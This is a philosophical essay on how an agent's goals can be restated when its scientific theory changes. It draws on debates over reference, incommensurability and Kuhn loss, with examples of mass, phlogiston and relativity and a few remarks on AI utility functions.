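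Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, summarizes the objections to description theories and causal theories of reference. Critics say that description theories cannot explain how terms keep their reference when theories change, and that the causal theory makes reference too easy. Many philosophers now combine the two. On this compromise, as Sankey (2006) describes it in *Incommensurability*, causal contact helps fix what a term refers to, but a minimal description has to specify what kind of thing the term is for, so that the term can fail to refer. "Phlogiston" fails to refer because combustion releases nothing of the right kind. Cummiskey, in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only a hybrid theory can account for such failures.

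Sankey concludes that rival theories of the same domain always share some reference, and that the thesis of semantic incommensurability has therefore collapsed. That may be right about whole theories, but a goal is stated in particular terms. The old and new chemists could both refer to mercury, but that doesn't help a chemist who wanted to collect a jar of phlogiston.

### Newton's two masses

Some old terms were connected to more than one real thing. Hartry Field, in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), used the example of mass, which Feyerabend had already cited as a term that changed its meaning. Newtonians believed that a body's mass is the same for every observer, and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In relativity no single quantity fits both beliefs. Rest mass, m, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the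 momentum, which is γmv, where γ is a factor that rises from 1 as the body speeds up. Relativistic mass, γm, gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity, but it varies with the observer.

Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word stood for. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we should see the term as "partially referring" to both. Field's own name for this was partial denotation, and it comes with a rule for deciding what was true in the old vocabulary:

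- A sentence is true if it is true on every reading of the term.
- It is false if it is false on every reading.
- Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

For example, if two bodies go through exactly the same motion, the one with more mass needs more force. This is true whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass, because γ is the same for both bodies at every moment. "A body's mass is the same for every observer" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true only of relativistic mass. Joining the two sentences with "and" therefore gives a false sentence, because each reading makes one half false.

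The example below applies the rule to a goal, using invented numbers. An agent that learned Newtonian physics prefers objects with more mass. It then accepts relativity and has to choose among three objects, whose speeds it measures relative to itself.

| Object | Speed | Rest mass | Relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| B | 0.8c | 8 kg | 13.3 kg |
| C | 0.6c | 6 kg | 7.5 kg |

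Both readings rank A and B above C, so the agent's preferences for A over C and for B over C survive. But the readings rank A and B differently, so "A has more mass than B" is neither true nor false, and the agent's old preference between them has become indeterminate. The agent can rule out C but has no basis for choosing between A and B.

The agent is not indifferent between A and B. If it were, adding half a kilogram to A would make it prefer A, but the two readings would still rank A and B differently after the addition. The agent resembles Raz's example of a person choosing between careers in law and music, except that the agent had a complete ranking before it learned the new physics.

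A more permissive rule, which philosophers call disjunctive, counts an old sentence as true if at least one reading makes it true. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* objects that past theories would then be true a priori. The more immediate problem for the agent is that "A has more mass than B" and "B has more mass than A" would both be true, so it would prefer each object to the other.

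Field's rule avoids this, but its verdicts depend on which readings of "mass" one admits, and the rule does not determine those. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, treats mass as a body's resistance to acceleration and points out that this resistance is greater along the body's line of motion than across it. Along that line it equals γ³m, which is 11.7 kg for C. Anyone who accepts this as a third reading must also give up the preference for A over C, because C ranks above A on this reading.

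In *Against Indeterminacy* (1977), John Earman and Arthur Fine replied that Newton's term referred determinately to rest mass. There is a good case for this if relativity is written in four dimensions. A body's velocity is then a vector with one component for time and three for space, u = (γc, γv), and its momentum is P = mu, where m is the rest mass. The spatial part of P is γmv, as before. So momentum is rest mass times velocity, provided that both momentum and velocity are four-dimensional. Rest mass is also the same for every observer, so it satisfies both Newtonian principles, and relativistic mass loses its main advantage.

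Many physicists now avoid relativistic mass altogether. Matt Strassler, a physicist who thinks the concept causes trouble, recalls a talk that Lev Okun gave at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center around 1989. Okun began by testing the audience on the two masses. Only one person answered correctly, so he lectured on mass instead of his planned topic.

The agent has a further reason to choose rest mass, which is that it gives the same ranking for every observer. The relativistic masses in the table hold only for an observer at rest relative to A. For an observer who sees A moving at 0.8c, in the direction in which C is moving away from A, A has a relativistic mass of 16.7 kg and C has 18.5 kg, so C has more mass. On the relativistic reading, then, which object has more mass depends on the observer, and even the preference for A over C survived only because the example had specified one.

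That is a reason to adopt rest mass from now on, but it doesn't quite show that Newton meant rest mass. At the speeds of the bodies he studied, nobody could have told the two masses apart by measurement. Earman and Fine have the stronger argument, in that one candidate preserves more of what Newtonians believed than the other. But their case depends on restating Newton's principles in a form that physicists invented two centuries later. If their case succeeds, the agent's goal carries over intact and A beats B. If it fails, the agent has to choose between the two masses, and rest mass is the sensible choice.

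### The goal of making dephlogisticated air

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly. He took it to be air without its phlogiston and named it dephlogisticated air, but today we call it oxygen. Phlogiston does not exist, so Priestley's name refers to nothing if its referent has to fit the description, but to oxygen if its referent is the gas he collected. According to *Reference, natural kinds and elements*, "dephlogisticated air" translated almost exactly as "oxygen", even though the word "dephlogisticated" had no equivalent in the new chemistry.

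Kitcher proposed in 1978 that different uses of the phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things, and *Genes* sets out the general theory. On this theory, every use of a term goes back to an initiating event. In some events, a person is in contact with a thing and means to refer to it. In others, a person decides to refer to whatever fits a description. We identify the event behind a particular use by looking for the best explanation of why the speaker said those words then. When Priestley described breathing the gas, the best explanation leads to the gas in the vessel, so the words referred to oxygen. When he wrote in general terms about air that has given up its phlogiston, they referred to nothing.

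Kitcher defines a term's reference potential as the full set of initiating events that a community accepts for it. Scientists use one word for several events because they assume that all of them lead to the same thing, and a revolution may show that they do not. Kitcher accepts that the reference potentials of old and new terms may fail to match, and is willing to call this incommensurability. But the mismatch does not prevent later scientists from saying, in their own language, what each old use referred to.

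On this view, one goal can be achievable and another impossible even though both use the same term. Suppose a chemist in 1775 writes an order for ten litres of dephlogisticated air, for more experiments like the last one. A modern supplier can fill the order with a cylinder of oxygen. But a chemist who wants to make dephlogisticated air by extracting the phlogiston from ordinary air cannot succeed, because phlogiston does not exist.

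It can therefore help to record in advance what a goal's wording is meant to refer to. Kitcher imagines two scientists introducing a term with a description. One intends to name a natural kind and will abandon the description if it turns out not to fit one. The other will keep the description whether or not it fits a natural kind. The designers of an artificial agent could attach an instruction to its goal saying which of these they intend, which would be easier than reconstructing their intentions after the theory changes.

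Many uses are hard to classify on Kitcher's account. Priestley thought the gas in the vessel was the same thing as air without phlogiston, so he had no reason to distinguish them. If he wrote that he hoped to make dephlogisticated air for patients with weak lungs, he may have had both in mind, and biographical evidence will not show which intention was dominant. One could then apply Field's rule, with the term referring to oxygen on one reading and to nothing on the other. The practical problem is milder than with mass, because making oxygen achieves the goal on one reading and no plan achieves it on the other. An agent therefore loses nothing by making oxygen, unless doing so takes resources it needs for other goals.

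Vocabulary is a poor guide to these outcomes. Aberdein (2018), in *Redefining Revolutions*, warns that a shared vocabulary may hide a conceptual change and that a new vocabulary may suggest one where nothing of substance has changed. An agent that checked its goals only for obsolete words would wrongly accept "mass", on Field's account of it, and wrongly reject "dephlogisticated air", on Kitcher's account of the chemist's order.

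### How near is near enough?

The philosopher David Lewis had a more general method for working out what a theory's terms refer to. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, begins with a theory that introduces some new terms and explains them using words that people already understand. The method goes like this:

1. Write the whole theory as one sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the new terms.
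2. Replace each new term with a variable to get T[x₁, …, xₙ].
3. Look for things in the world that make this formula true when one puts them in place of the variables. Lewis called such a set of things a realisation of the theory.
4. If there is exactly one realisation, the new terms name its members. If there is none, or more than one, they name nothing.

Applied strictly, this rule would leave most terms of past science referring to nothing, because most old theories were at least slightly false. Lewis therefore suggested that the terms might name whatever "comes nearest to realizing the theory, if it comes near enough". He thought nothing comes close to realizing phlogiston theory. Real atoms come much closer to realizing John Dalton's atomic theory. Dalton believed that all atoms of an element weigh the same, which is false because elements have isotopes, but nobody concluded from isotopes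 that there are no atoms. A goal stated in terms of Dalton's atoms would carry over to the later theory.

Lewis's treatment is harsher than Field's when two candidates come equally close to fitting the old theory. If one extends step 4 to near fits, and rest mass and relativistic mass fit Newton's theory equally well, then "mass" refers to nothing. The agent in the illustration would then lose its preference for A over C, even though both readings support that preference. Field's rule keeps whatever the candidates agree on, which seems better for an agent that has to act.

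In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Lewis applied the idea of a near fit to the word "value". He proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to want it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. He conceded that this might not fit everything people expect of a value. There are many values if an imperfect fit is good enough, but none if the fit must be perfect, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued. Lewis thought the choice between these ways of speaking was largely a matter of temperament. But the choice matters for an agent whose goal is to promote what is valuable, because the agent would have nothing to promote if the fit had to be perfect.

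Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, offers a less personal test: how many rival candidates are close to the description? Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. There must be ten coins, because there can't be 10.2. A description can contain large errors and still pick out one thing if the candidates are sparse, but any error matters if they are dense. For example, 22/7 and 355/113 are both close to π, but they are different numbers. Norton objects to Twin Earth on similar grounds, since chemistry allows no second compound with all the familiar properties of water.

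Norton argues that "temperature" kept its reference because physics has no other similar quantity for it to refer to. In statistical physics, temperature is the number that determines whether two bodies in contact will stay in thermal equilibrium, and it equals mean kinetic energy, up to a constant factor, only in special cases. This would help de Blanc's agent with its gas of a hundred molecules. While the gas is in equilibrium with steady surroundings, its energy fluctuates but its temperature in Norton's sense does not, so the agent should aim for steady surroundings. Norton says the same of "mass", but here the argument is weaker because it relies on Newton's and Einstein's theories agreeing at low speeds. Rest mass and relativistic mass also agree with each other at those speeds, so "mass" could refer to either.

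Norton doubts the test can settle the general dispute, because whether people see the candidates as sparse or dense depends on whether they think theories describe an independent reality. Philosophy of language may not offer a neutral way to settle it either. *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning* argues that different chemical theories may require incompatible theories of reference to make sense of what each describes.

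Papineau agrees that nothing settles which of a theory's assumptions define its terms, but argues that this rarely matters because the reference is usually determinate anyway. He says people need to tighten the definition only when it isn't. One of his examples is "belief". Some models of the mind, based on networks of simple connected units, suggest that no mental state has the internal structure that people commonly ascribe to beliefs. Papineau thinks that if this is right, it is indeterminate whether beliefs exist. A teacher who wants to correct pupils' false beliefs would surely carry on without an answer to that question. The teacher would take "belief" to cover whatever leads pupils to give the wrong answers, and would be right to, since the point of the goal was to improve those answers.

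When one party sets a goal and another carries it out, whoever tightens the goal's definition decides what the first party gets. Physicists could settle on rest mass for convenience without leaving anyone worse off, but a supplier who may decide what counts as near enough has a reason to choose whatever is cheapest to supply. The chemist who ordered the ten litres is better placed to judge whether oxygen will do, but only after learning enough of the new chemistry to understand the offer.

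## Whether the old vocabulary can be translated, learned or kept

Kuhn denied that a chemist who had learned both the old and the new chemistry could translate an order for dephlogisticated air from one vocabulary into the other. Some of his critics thought this denial made no sense. If Kuhn is right, an agent could understand its old goal perfectly and still be unable to restate it in the new vocabulary. It might then try to keep the old terms for its goals and use the new ones only for predictions.

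### Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages

The American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the idea that people in different periods or cultures have different conceptual schemes, or systems of categories for organising experience. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, took "incommensurable" to be Kuhn and Feyerabend's word for "not intertranslatable", and remarked that Kuhn describes the science of the past brilliantly in modern English. He began with languages that we could not translate at all. His argument goes roughly like this:

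1. People share a conceptual scheme if someone can translate their languages into each other. So a scheme completely different from ours would need a language that nobody could translate into ours.
2. Speaking requires many precise beliefs and intentions. For example, someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to come across as believing it.
3. We can hardly credit speakers with such precise attitudes unless we can translate their words.
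4. So any evidence that we cannot translate an activity at all is also evidence that it is not speech.
5. So nobody could have good grounds for thinking that they had found a completely untranslatable language.

Davidson admitted that the case remains obscure until someone explains the connection in step 3, so he also argued from the nature of truth. He thought that to say that a scheme's sentences fit all possible experience is just to say that they are true. A different scheme would then be largely true but untranslatable. But the logician Alfred Tarski had explained truth in a language by pairing each sentence with a translation, as in "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Davidson concluded that we cannot make sense of truth in a language apart from translation. A critic can reply that this limits only how we explain truth, and that there may be truths we cannot explain.

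Davidson also considered a chain of languages in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we could know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian, since we have only our own translation of what they tell us. This doubt is less convincing for an agent that revises its world model in many small steps and restates its goal each time, because it could keep a record of every restatement. Even if each step is acceptable, the total change could be large. If each of a hundred restatements altered the verdict on a random 1 per cent of cases, only about 37 per cent of cases would be unaffected.

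Davidson's treatment of partial failure is more relevant to Kuhn, because Kuhn insisted that he had never meant that translation fails for whole languages, in a posthumously published reply to Richard Rorty and Hilary Putnam (Kuhn, 2014). At first, an interpreter knows only which sentences a speaker accepts, and must work out both what they mean and what the speaker believes. Davidson held that the interpreter can do this only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. In his example, a companion with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast further back. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, but more probably uses "yawl" differently. We can consider these explanations only because we and the companion agree on so much else, including that there is a boat.

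Davidson thought that we need not describe such a case as a difference in concepts rather than a difference in opinion. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own.

For someone with a goal, though, the choice of description can matter. Ptolemaic astronomers accepted the sentence "The sun is a planet." If "planet" meant a body that moves against the fixed stars, they were right, and their goal of observing every planet still requires them to watch the sun. But they were wrong if "planet" already meant what it means to us, and then anyone pursuing that goal should stop watching the sun. Davidson's principle favours the first reading because it makes the astronomers right more often. That reading also fits what they were doing when they observed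 the sky.

### Learning a language without translating it

According to *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation* (Kindi, 2019), people supposed until the 1960s that literature was very hard to translate but that scientific texts posed no problem. Kuhn came to think that scientific texts could be just as difficult. In his 1982 paper, he argued that a historian can and must interpret an old theory in a later language, but cannot translate it into that language. A translator replaces the sentences of a text with equivalent ones, whereas a historian writing about Priestley's phlogiston chemistry has to learn some of its old words and then teach them to readers. By teaching such words, Kuhn could describe old science in modern English without translating it.

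In *The Road since Structure*, Kuhn compared the historian to a linguist imagined by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word might mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and Quine held that pointing could not settle which. Kuhn thought the linguist was a language learner, not a translator as Quine had said, and could become bilingual yet still be unable to translate.

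As Sankey explains, Quine claimed that several incompatible translations can be equally good, with no fact about which is correct. Kuhn thought there is something to get right, but every translation gets part of it wrong. If Quine is right, an agent may adopt any restatement of its goal that fits how people used the old words. The agent has to decide which loss matters least if Kuhn is right. Kuhn said that a translator's best compromise for one purpose may not be the best for another.

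Sankey points out that a phrase in the new language can sometimes replace a single old word, but Kuhn argued that the phrases needed to explain "phlogiston" include "principle" and "element" in their old senses. Chemists had to learn these words together before they could apply any of them, and modern chemistry has no group of words related to one another in the same way.

Davidson could reply that once readers have learned the word "phlogiston", it belongs to English and there is nothing left to translate. Kuhn allowed that speakers can add old terms to a new lexicon, but only if they keep those terms strictly separate and reserve them for special purposes, because mixing them with the new terms would break the no-overlap principle. The two philosophers seem to agree about what historians can do, but they disagree about whether English with a separate set of old chemical terms is one language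 or two.

An agent with an old goal need not settle that, but it does need to recognise which outcomes in its new model would satisfy the goal. Fluency in the old language may not be enough. A historian who has mastered phlogiston chemistry knows what an eighteenth-century chemist meant by extracting the phlogiston from air, and also knows that no procedure will do it.

### What relativity lacks that classical kinematics has

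It is hard to prove that nobody can translate a natural language, since a better translator may always come along. Logicians can sometimes prove this kind of result for formal theories. Lefever and Székely (2017), in *Comparing Classical and Relativistic Kinematics in First-Order Logic*, did so for kinematics, the part of physics that describes motion without mentioning forces. First-order logic is a standard formal language for making statements about individual things, which in this case are bodies and numbers. Both theories have the same basic terms, which cover arithmetic, light signals, inertial (unaccelerated) observers, and where and when an observer locates a body. They also share several axioms, such as that inertial observers move in straight lines relative to one another. The main differences are these:

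| | Classical kinematics | Special relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Time between two events | the same for all inertial observers | can differ between observers |
| Speed of light | the same in every direction for observers at rest in the ether | the same in every direction for all inertial observers |
| Possible speeds of inertial observers | any finite speed | any speed below that of light |

The ether was the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light.

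A translation here replaces each basic term of one theory with a formula of the other and leaves logical words such as "not" and "every" unchanged. If it turns every theorem of the first theory into a theorem of the second, logicians call it an interpretation. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each has an interpretation in the other and the two interpretations undo each other, so that translating a sentence into the other theory and back gives a sentence provably equivalent to the original.

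Lefever and Székely proved that special relativity has an interpretation in classical kinematics. To see how it works, take a classical observer moving through the ether at speed v, and let c be the speed of light in the ether. The observer sends a light signal to a distant event at time t₀, receives the reflection at t₂, and assumes that the signal took equally long each way. The observer therefore dates the event to (t₀ + t₂)/2 and puts its distance at c(t₂ − t₀)/2. If the event happened at position x and time t in the ether's coordinates, then

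t₀ = (ct − x)/(c − v) and t₂ = (ct + x)/(c + v).

Substituting these values and multiplying both results by √(1 − v²/c²), which amounts to slowing the observer's clock, gives

t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²) and x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²).

These are the Lorentz transformations, the rules in relativity for converting one observer's coordinates into another's. A classical physicist can therefore accept every theorem of relativistic kinematics as true of the coordinates that slower-than-light observers assign in this way.

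However, an agent that has moved from classical physics to relativity needs a translation in the opposite direction, and Lefever and Székely proved that no such interpretation exists. In some models of relativity, a symmetry takes any inertial observer to any other, so any formula true of one is true of all. In classical kinematics, observers differ in how fast they move through the ether, so a translation would have to express a difference that the language of relativity cannot express.

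Lefever and Székely close the gap by adding one basic term to special relativity, for a class of ether observers, with an axiom that the class consists of some inertial observer and all the others at rest relative to it. With this addition, special relativity is definitionally equivalent to classical kinematics. Nothing has to be removed from the classical theory, although the proof temporarily removes its faster-than-light observers. Getting relativity from classical kinematics requires removing only one concept, the ether, but removing it also changes the concepts of space and time.

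Suppose a classical agent has the goal of making two beacons, one light-second apart, flash at the same moment. In relativity, observers disagree about which events are simultaneous. If the beacons flash together according to observers at rest beside them, a crew flying along the line between them at 0.6c will find the flashes 0.75 seconds apart. The goal carries over only if the agent chooses a class of observers to treat as at rest in the ether, which is exactly the choice the theorem identifies. "At the same moment" then has a definite meaning again, but the new axiom does not determine which class to choose. The agent could choose observers at rest relative to the beacons, or those to whom the radiation left over from the early universe looks most uniform.

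Lefever and Székely's definition of translation also requires bodies to correspond to bodies. A looser definition might let the translator name one observer and treat that observer as at rest, but this would involve the same choice.

Even when two theories are definitionally equivalent, the translation between them can be a poor guide to restating a goal. One step of the proof shows that classical kinematics without faster-than-light observers is equivalent to classical kinematics with them. If the speed of light is 1, the translation replaces each speed v through the ether with v/(1 − v), so 0.5 becomes 1 and 0.9 becomes 9. Lefever and Székely acknowledge that this replacement has no physical basis. The translation preserves every theorem, but it would change the goal of sending a probe through the ether at 0.9 times the speed of light into the goal of sending it at nine times the speed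 of light.

### Predicting in new terms and valuing in old ones

If a historian can be bilingual, perhaps an agent can be too. It would predict events with its new theory and evaluate them in its old terms. Dai thinks people do much the same with physics and their everyday model. A cook who wonders whether a pan will burn someone can use physics to estimate its temperature, then go back to thinking about hands and pain.

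Kuhn and Feyerabend give reasons to be careful. Suppose the observatory's staff keep their old instruction to observe every planet, and then learn from Copernicus that the earth is a planet. Together, the two sentences imply that they should point a telescope at the ground. The argument looks valid, but "planet" has its Ptolemaic meaning in the instruction and its Copernican meaning in the new fact. Kuhn's rule about separating old terms should prevent this kind of mistake. The staff could follow it by writing "Ptolemaic planet" in the instruction.

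Feyerabend's view creates a more serious difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that predictions from one of two incommensurable theories have no logical relations with predictions from the other. A bilingual agent needs such relations whenever it acts, because it has to get from "this plan will have result R", in new terms, to "R is good", in old ones. The cook can do this because "the pan is hot" belongs to both vocabularies. There will usually be enough shared terms if meaning change is as local as Kuhn thought, but there may be none if it is as sweeping as Feyerabend thought. The cook's success suggests that Feyerabend overstated the problem.

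Dai doubts that the human method would keep working in a future where minds are very different. In the everyday model, exactly one object has the label "self", and a selfish person gives that object special treatment. If a huge number of copies of the person were running on different kinds of hardware, the model would not specify which of them should have the label. Dai also imagines people merging into group minds with no clear boundaries, which might make it impossible to count them. In an online reply, one reader asked how someone who wants to give everyone's views equal weight should deal with uploading (running a person's mind on a computer). Giving each copy a vote would let people win elections by copying themselves, but making all the copies share one vote would deny a separate vote to copies that have come to disagree.

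Bilingualism fails in these cases even though the agent understands both vocabularies. People who learned the word "self" in the ordinary way never had to decide how to apply it to copies, so even complete mastery of the word would not tell the agent what to do. Such cases can actually arise for a computer program, since anyone who has its files can run a second copy.

### Goals that never need restating

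Another approach is to design an agent so that changes in its theory cannot affect its goal, for example by defining the goal over sensory inputs, as in AIXI. De Blanc objected that such inputs are only a proxy for what the designers want, and listed the replacement of an agent's sensors as an unsolved problem. If a robot exchanged its camera for a radar set, its utility function might be undefined for the new kind of input, which is the failure this design was supposed to prevent.

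Another objection, which Feyerabend raised about instruments, is that observation depends on theory. In Kuhn's example, a Newtonian sees a pendulum where an Aristotelian saw a body in constrained fall. The objection applies to a robot whose goal is to receive camera images that show coins, because someone must decide which images show coins, and so the goal still depends on the concept of a coin. It doesn't apply to AIXI, whose reward is a number that it can add up without interpreting anything. Designers can avoid the objection only by using a signal this simple, and then it is hard to see why they would care about the signal for its own sake.

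Another approach is to ensure that the agent never gives up its original ontology. In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argued that this would happen automatically if the designers stated the agent's initial probabilities and its utility function in the same ontology. Faced with surprising evidence, such an agent would either become increasingly confused or model the evidence using the ontology it already had. Its utility function would apply in either case. The commenter added that if people had written that function, it might no longer correspond to reality as they intended.

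Lefever and Székely's interpretation of relativity in classical kinematics shows how an agent might keep the old vocabulary. A classical agent could continue to believe in the ether and absolute time, treat the Lorentz transformations as facts about how moving observers measure things, and assume that nothing moves faster than light. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had a similar theory. The goal of making two beacons flash at the same moment would remain definite, so the agent would not have to choose a class of observers. But if every measurement fits relativity, no experiment can show which observers are at rest in the ether, so the agent could never find out whether it had succeeded.

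In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), the AI researcher Abram Demski proposed changing what preferences are about. He criticised a view he called reductive utility, on which an agent's utility function assigns a number to each possible physical configuration of the universe. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function must include a way to detect them in an arrangement of basic physical things. Demski's alternative, based on work by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, assigns utilities directly to events, such as "there is a coin in the jar", without assuming that there are complete descriptions of the world underneath. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience.

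The utilities must be consistent with the agent's probabilities. If A and B cannot both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose the coin-collecting robot gives "there is a coin in the jar" a utility of 1 and "there is no coin in the jar" a utility of 0, and cares about nothing else. It then learns particle physics and predicts that some plan will produce the particle arrangement X. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a coin in the jar given X, the formula gives X a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The robot can therefore compare plans even though nobody has defined "coin" in terms of particles. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions like these.

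The robot still needs a probability that there is a coin given X, and the formula does not supply one. A reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that the ontology problem was real but thought the proposal was at best a hint of a solution, because it did not specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise the propositions' utilities after new observations. The framework also requires that the agent can join any two events with "and", so its old and new terms must fit together in one language. Feyerabend would not have allowed this for statements from incommensurable theories, and Kuhn would have allowed it only with precautions.

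The robot might know the position of every particle in a half-melted coin and still assign a probability of 0.5 to its being a coin. A probability of 0.5 normally means there is something left to find out, but here there may be nothing, because the people who set the goal never decided whether half-melted coins count. The robot can still act on the number, and will value the object at exactly half a coin, although its owner might consider the object worthless or as good as any other coin.

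## Kuhn loss: problems the new theory no longer solves or asks

An agent that keeps its goals in their old vocabulary relies on its new theory to predict which plans will achieve them. Kuhn thought that a successful new theory solves more problems overall than the old one but may do worse on some of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists after a revolution may have no explanation for something their predecessors thought they had explained, which philosophers call Kuhn loss. If a goal depends on one of the lost explanations, even a perfect understanding of the goal's words will not be enough for the agent to achieve it.

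### Lost explanations and dropped questions

*On correspondence* (Hartmann, 2002) quotes the philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene's list of Kuhn losses, which includes two that are easy to confuse. Scientists lose an explanation when they still accept that a phenomenon is real but can no longer account for it. They drop a question when they stop thinking that their field ought to account for the phenomenon.

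When Newton's physics replaced Descartes's, physicists lost an explanation and dropped a question. Descartes thought that a whirlpool of fine matter carries the planets around the sun, which explained why they all travel in the same direction. Newtonians could still see this pattern, but Newton's laws do not explain it, because a planet going the other way would obey them equally well. Astronomers now think the planets share a direction because they formed from a single rotating cloud. Descartes could also explain how the sun affects a distant planet, since the matter between them pushes the planet along. Many Newtonians eventually stopped asking how the sun does this.

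A lost explanation is easier to notice than a dropped question, because the new theory still describes the thing that needs explaining. Someone who has learned only the new theory may never hear of the question. According to *Kuhn Losses Regained* (Midwinter and Janssen, 2012), Kuhn thought this happens because scientists rewrite their textbooks after each revolution and present the subject as a steady accumulation of results, with no losses.

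According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn later specified that a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some qualitative explanations. If that is right, a goal such as keeping a crash below a certain kinetic energy is fairly likely to survive a change of theory, while a goal such as understanding why metals shine is less likely to.

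### Post's denial and Laudan's examples

The term "Kuhn loss" seems to come from the philosopher of science Heinz Post, who used it in a 1971 article to argue that such losses do not happen. Post had studied about three centuries of physics and chemistry, and concluded that an acceptable new theory always accounts for the well-confirmed part of the old one. Hartmann states this principle in symbols. Let S be the old theory, L the new one, and S* and L* their well-confirmed parts. Let Q be a condition such as "all speeds are low", and let T be a translation from the new vocabulary into the old. Post's principle is then

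S* = T(L restricted to Q),

and the claim that there are no Kuhn losses is

S* = S* ∩ L*.

The second equation means that every well-confirmed result of the old theory is also a well-confirmed result of the new one. One of Post's favourite examples was the periodic table. Quantum mechanics completely changed the explanation of the table but left the order of the elements as it was.

Post found only one clear exception to his principle, quantum mechanics, because nobody can strictly reduce it to classical mechanics. He blamed this on the theory's supposed incompleteness, and thought that theories which violate his principle belong in the "wastepaper basket". Hartmann observes that this exception is the best theory we have. It therefore seems more reasonable to doubt the principle than the theory.

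The formula also assumes a translation T, which Kuhn thought scientists often could not provide. And it does not specify who decides which results belong in S*. Post conceded that the successful part of an old theory may look smaller to someone who accepts the new one. But if supporters of the new theory may remove old successes from S* after the revolution, they can always report that nothing was lost. Hoyningen-Huene calls the point of view of the old theory's supporters the loser's perspective. An agent with an old goal has reason to adopt this perspective, at least at first, because the goal came from someone who held the old theory.

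The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that losses are common. Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, lists Laudan's examples from physics, including the changes from Ptolemy to Copernicus, from Descartes to Newton, and from theories of the ether to relativity. Saunders sides with Post but concedes that one can always find some theorem or explanation with no exact counterpart in the new theory. The important question is which losses are significant, and Saunders thinks answering it requires a value judgement.

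Many of Laudan's losses look minor by Saunders's standards, which count only mathematical theories with detailed empirical support. Copernicus dropped Ptolemy's equant, a point away from the centre of a planet's main circle, from which the motion around that circle looks uniform. But he kept the method of adding circular motions together. If one represents the plane of the orbit by complex numbers, a planet moving on one circle whose centre moves on another has the position

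z(t) = c₁e^(iω₁t) + c₂e^(iω₂t),

where the sizes of c₁ and c₂ give the radii of the circles, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the rates of rotation. Adding more circles adds more terms of the same form. Physicists still use such sums, under the name of Fourier analysis.

Saunders argues that physicists lost no solution when they gave up the ether. They had hoped to explain electromagnetism as a mechanical process in the ether, but no model of this kind ever worked, so they abandoned only a strategy for solving the problem. It is fair to require that a Kuhn loss be the loss of something people had actually achieved, and it is doubtful that several of the standard examples meet this requirement.

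### Why metals are alike

The best-known example comes from chemistry. Georg Stahl, who developed the phlogiston theory in the early eighteenth century, thought that a metal consists of phlogiston and a calx, the powder left after heating the metal in air. Heating the calx with charcoal, supposedly rich in phlogiston, turned it back into metal. Metals resemble one another more than their calxes do, so it was natural to attribute what they share, such as their shine, to a common ingredient. Lavoisier held instead that metals are elements and that a calx is a metal combined with oxygen. On this account, calxes share an ingredient but metals do not, so Lavoisier's chemists could not explain the resemblance between metals in the same way.

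Kuhn thought that chemists could not explain the properties of metals again until physicists attributed them to a "sea" of free electrons. He also claimed that chemists dropped the question because their standards had changed, and a theory's failure to explain the qualities of substances no longer counted against it.

Blumenthal (2013), in *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, denies both claims. Phlogiston was supposed to be present in sulphur, phosphorus and everything else that burns, so it could not explain what is special about metals. If free electrons had restored the phlogiston explanation, sulphur would need a sea of them too. Blumenthal also finds no historical evidence that chemists changed their standards.

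A defender of Kuhn could reply that the old chemists distinguished these substances by their other ingredients. Blumenthal and Ladyman (2017) report in *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* that Stahl took sulphur to be a compound of phlogiston and sulphuric acid. So metals might be alike because each is phlogiston combined with a calx. But this explanation needs a further rule that phlogiston makes a calx shiny and an acid flammable, which the theory gave no reason for. Stahl and his followers also used phlogiston to explain malleability, colour, odour and flavour. Lavoisier complained that phlogiston was so vague a principle that it could fit any explanation.

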